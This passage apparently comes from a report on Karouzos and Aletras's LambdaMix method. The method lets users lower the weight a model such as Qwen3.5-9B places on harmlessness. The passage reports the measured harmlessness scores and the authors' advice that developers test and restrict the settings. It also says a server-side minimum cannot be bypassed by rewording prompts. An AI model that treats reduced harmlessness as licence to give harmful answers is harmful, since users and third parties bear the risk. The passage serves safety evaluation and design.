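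A working harmlessness control lets users lower the weight on harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that this may produce more harmful responses, and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's mean harmlessness stayed above 6.6 at every setting, well on the safe side of Safe RLHF's limit of zero, though a few answers could still have been harmful. Because the server sets the adapter mixture, an operator can enforce a minimum weight on harmlessness that users cannot change by rewording their prompts.
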